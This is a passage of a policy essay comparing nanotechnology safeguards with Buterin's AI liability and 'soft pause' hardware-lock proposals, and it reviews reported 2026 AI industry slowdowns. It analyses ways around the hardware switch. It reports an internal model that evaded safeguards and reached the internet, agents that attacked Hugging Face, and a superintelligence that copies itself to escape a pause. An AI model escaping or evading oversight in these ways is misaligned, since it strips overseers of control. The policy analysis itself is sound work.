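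Constructors that take broadcast instructions share a weakness with cells. A virus reproduces by sending its own messages to a cell's ribosomes, and anyone who could imitate the broadcast could take over the constructors in the same way. The Foresight guidelines therefore recommended encrypting the instructions. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses.

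Kurzweil wanted to ban replicators that carry their own codes. Under the broadcast architecture, replicators would have to receive their codes from outside. He acknowledged that this is impossible in biology, since every germ carries its own code, so the architecture offers no protection against engineered disease, the danger he expected first. He hoped that nanotechnology might eventually replace the DNA in living cells with codes from outside. In nanomachines, the architecture prevents accidents and thwarts thieves who steal a few constructors, but it cannot stop a skilled enemy from designing a replicator that carries its own codes.

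### Why Buterin added restraints

In 2023 Buterin asked developers not to build risky forms of superintelligence, but he had no plan for those who built them anyway. Critics who thought the defenses would come too late told him that governments would also have to slow the dangerous work, even if this upset powerful people. In *d/acc*, he considered what regulation he would support if superintelligence were only five years away, though he thought it might take fifty.

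Buterin was wary of most existing proposals. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety measures from developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. Buterin disagreed with critics who said it threatened open-source AI, but he came to think it was too closely tailored to the AI of its day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. A law based on training costs might soon have missed the most dangerous systems. He therefore looked for rules that did not depend on predicting what AI would look like.

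### Who should pay for the harm

Legal liability was his first choice, because a court can award damages for harms that no lawmaker foresaw. He considered four groups who might have to pay.

Users decide what an AI does, so making them liable gives them a reason to choose tools that keep checking what the user wants. User liability also gives developers less reason to spy on customers or keep their programs secret. But many users are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. Buterin thought people overstated this problem, since the average customer of an AI company is worth suing and would demand a safe product.

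Deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, usually have more money than users, but there is no deployer to sue when someone runs an open-source model at home. Buterin could accept this gap because he expected the most powerful models to be closed.

Developers can make a model safer before anyone uses it, but they cannot control what others do with it once it is published. Buterin suggested treating liability as a "tax" on control. A company could release something it does not control, but one that kept control would have to use part of that control, say 20 percent, for purposes set by law.

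The fourth group is the owners of computers or laboratories that an AI takes over. Holding them liable would reward good security, but they cannot pay more than they have. Suppose a laboratory worth $5 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an AI will hijack its equipment and cause $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the laboratory can lose only its $5 million, so its own expected loss is $500 a year. It would not spend $50,000 a year on security that removed the danger, even though this would prevent ten times as much expected harm.

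Joy's suggestion from 2000 would help here. If the laboratory had to insure itself for the full $5 billion, a fair premium would be about $500,000 a year, and an insurer would lower it in return for better security. The law would also have to ensure that the insurer could pay. But insurance cannot cover an AI that might kill everyone, and Buterin admits that liability does little to restrain militaries and others above the law.

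### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the soft pause, with its cut of 90 to 99 percent in computing power. He mentioned earlier proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location, then sketched a more advanced version:

1. Manufacturers build a tamper-resistant security chip into every industrial AI processor, though not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies each sign a message that allows the processors to keep running. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties.
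3. The security chip checks for all three signatures. If any is missing, the processor stops.
4. Because the message names no particular device, the same signatures work for every processor in the world.

The last step matters most to Buterin because the bodies have no practical way to authorize one processor without authorizing them all, whereas a government that orders companies to shut down can quietly exempt its army. The security chips could also require proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain, so nobody could secretly send them to a favored user. Buterin counts the nuisance of a weekly connection as an advantage because it would discourage governments from extending the system to home computers.

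Because all three signatures are required, any one body can stop the world's AI by refusing to sign. Suppose each body has an even chance of recognizing a real danger in time and refusing. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. But if each body also has a 5 percent chance every year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel or a stolen key, AI would stop needlessly in about one year out of seven. Buterin thought that merely having the switch would do developers little harm, but that is true only if the three bodies, which he did not name, are very reliable.

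### A missing plan and a lock

Merkle's design and Buterin's both make a dangerous system depend on continued permission from outside. Foresight's rule about termination dates is even closer to the soft pause, since a processor that needs new signatures every week in effect has a termination date, which each set of signatures postpones by a week.

| | Broadcast architecture | Soft pause |
|---|---|---|
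| What needs permission | Each step in building anything, including a copy | Running an industrial AI processor for another week |
| Who gives it | Whoever runs the central computer | Three international bodies, which must all agree |
| What happens without it | The constructor does not know what to do | A working processor shuts itself off |
| Whether copies can escape | Copies need the same broadcast | AI software can move to processors without the security chip |

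The broadcast architecture is the stronger barrier because a stolen constructor is useless without the plans, while a stolen AI processor works fully once somebody defeats the lock. The soft pause also controls only the hardware, so a superintelligence that had already copied itself onto ordinary computers could keep running there, though probably much more slowly.

Buterin's design limits the power of whoever gives permission better than Merkle's does. The operator of Merkle's computer can tell the constructors to build anything, including weapons. The three bodies in Buterin's design can only let every processor run or stop them all, and each can veto the others. This fits d/acc's distrust of central authority, although the power to halt the world's AI is still great.

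AI processors are also easier to control than nanomachines would be. Jacobstein noted that mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. Advanced AI processors come from a few extremely expensive factories, so in this respect they are more like the scarce materials in nuclear weapons.

### How much time a cut would gain

An illustrative calculation shows what Buterin's percentages might mean. Suppose the computing power available for AI grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Effective computing power then grows 15-fold a year. If a pause leaves a fraction *f* of the hardware running, it takes developers back by

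years undone = ln(1/*f*) / ln 15

A 90 percent cut in hardware undoes about 0.85 years of growth, and a 99 percent cut undoes about 1.7 years. These figures depend on both growth rates, and an AI's abilities may not rise at the same rate as computing power.

A hardware cut would hold AI back until better algorithms made up for the lost computing power. If hardware stayed at a tenth of its earlier level while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective computing power would return to its old level after about 2.1 years, or about 4.2 years if the cut were 99 percent. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers test their ideas on the same processors. A 90 percent cut could therefore be just enough to hold AI below a dangerous level for the two years Buterin had in mind.

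The end of the pause could be dangerous too. If factories kept making processors for those two years, there would be 25 times as many as before. With algorithms nine times better, effective computing power would be 225 times what it was when the pause began, the same as after two years of uninterrupted growth. AI developers could catch up within days, while the defenses would have had only two years to improve. Governments could avoid such a jump by limiting production or restarting the processors gradually, but a switch that treats every device alike is badly suited to a gradual restart. The designers might solve this by letting each signature authorize a limited number of hours.

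### Ways around the switch

Processors already in use have no such lock. If the total stock grows fivefold a year, unlocked processors would still provide 20 percent of the world's computing power a year after a rule took effect, 4 percent after two years and 0.8 percent after three. At that rate, the locks could be used to cut the world's computing power by 90 percent after about a year and a half, but by 99 percent only after nearly three years. Governments would therefore have to require the locks long before they knew whether they needed them. Nearly two years after Buterin's essay, no government is publicly known to have required them.

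Smugglers would keep some processors out of the system. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network accused of shipping, or trying to ship, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia processors to China. If 5 percent of all processors had no working lock, the switch could still cut computing power by 95 percent, but the rule-breakers would then own the world's most powerful AI computers. Random inspections, which Buterin recommended, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

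Military exemptions are a harder problem. Under the common signature, a government could not exempt its army's processors once the lock was installed, but it could order processors without the lock from a factory on its own territory. Rival governments would suspect one another of doing this, and each would have a reason to do it first. The switch therefore depends on an international agreement that covers armies, and Buterin himself observed that the world was becoming less cooperative.

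Buterin called both liability and the switch "temporary stopgaps", because hardware keeps improving. He argued that computing power could decide a fast conflict between people and a runaway AI. But a pause would have lasting value only if governments used it to install defenses, and they would have to work without much of the AI that might have helped them.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to slow themselves down without any switch. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He called the comparison imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. He also mentioned a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and "pacing the frontier", the title of an open letter that year.

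Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was improving too quickly for safety work to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

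Dario Amodei wanted outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then talks with authoritarian governments, but he did not ask for a halt. He thought that even "an extra year or two", about as long as Buterin's soft pause would last, could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

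Both companies have since accepted some delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using the time to move staff to safety work and train sensitive models on isolated computers, while smaller research projects continued.

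*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial for a company acting alone, but at the growth rates above, a 90 percent cut in computing power would undo about 44 weeks of progress across the industry.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving toward a cliff in thick fog, where slowing down is not enough. If dangerous AI is six model generations away, as he supposed for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the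 law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

OpenAI's leaders proposed capping how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and raising the cap as safety methods improved. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the expense of human control. The cap would require a way to measure intelligence. UA.News reports, in the Chinese-language *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, that OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories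 calculate perplexity differently. Buterin's complaint about the California bill was that a limit based on training costs could quickly become obsolete, and the same could happen to one based on perplexity.

Amodei suggested that Congress either limit the computing power used to improve AI or forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. He preferred the second option, which is closer to fine-grained relinquishment than to the soft pause because it would restrict particular systems and let the rest of the field continue. His embedded evaluators would also improve on Foresight's scorecards, because companies could no longer grade themselves. Until Congress acts, though, each company decides when to end its own pause.

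Such voluntary restraint puts careful developers at a disadvantage. The Foresight guidelines were meant to do the reverse by shutting violators out of markets. OpenAI wants common standards to avoid penalizing careful developers, but competitors who agree to slow down together might be breaking antitrust law, and UA.News reports that the company asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Zvi Mowshowitz had a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thought Anthropic encouraged others to race toward superintelligence by racing toward it itself, and that its safety standards would still be "woefully inadequate" even if everyone copied them.

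Amodei and Buterin also disagree about China. Amodei supports keeping advanced processors and the equipment to make them away from China, so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Buterin objected in 2025 that export controls depend on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and he thought it safer to limit everyone equally. His approach is fairer and would give China more reason to cooperate, but it protects nobody if China agrees to the limits and then evades them. Amodei's approach works without China's consent, though it gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop processors that cannot be switched off from abroad.

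The American government has not agreed to a general slowdown. President Trump was skeptical of Amodei's appeal, and in late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Jensen Huang also rejected the call to slow down. His company, Nvidia, sells most of the processors that a soft pause would switch off, so he has an obvious financial interest in rejecting it. The laboratories could save billions by training fewer models and might benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals, and critics have said that they have a financial interest in slowing down.
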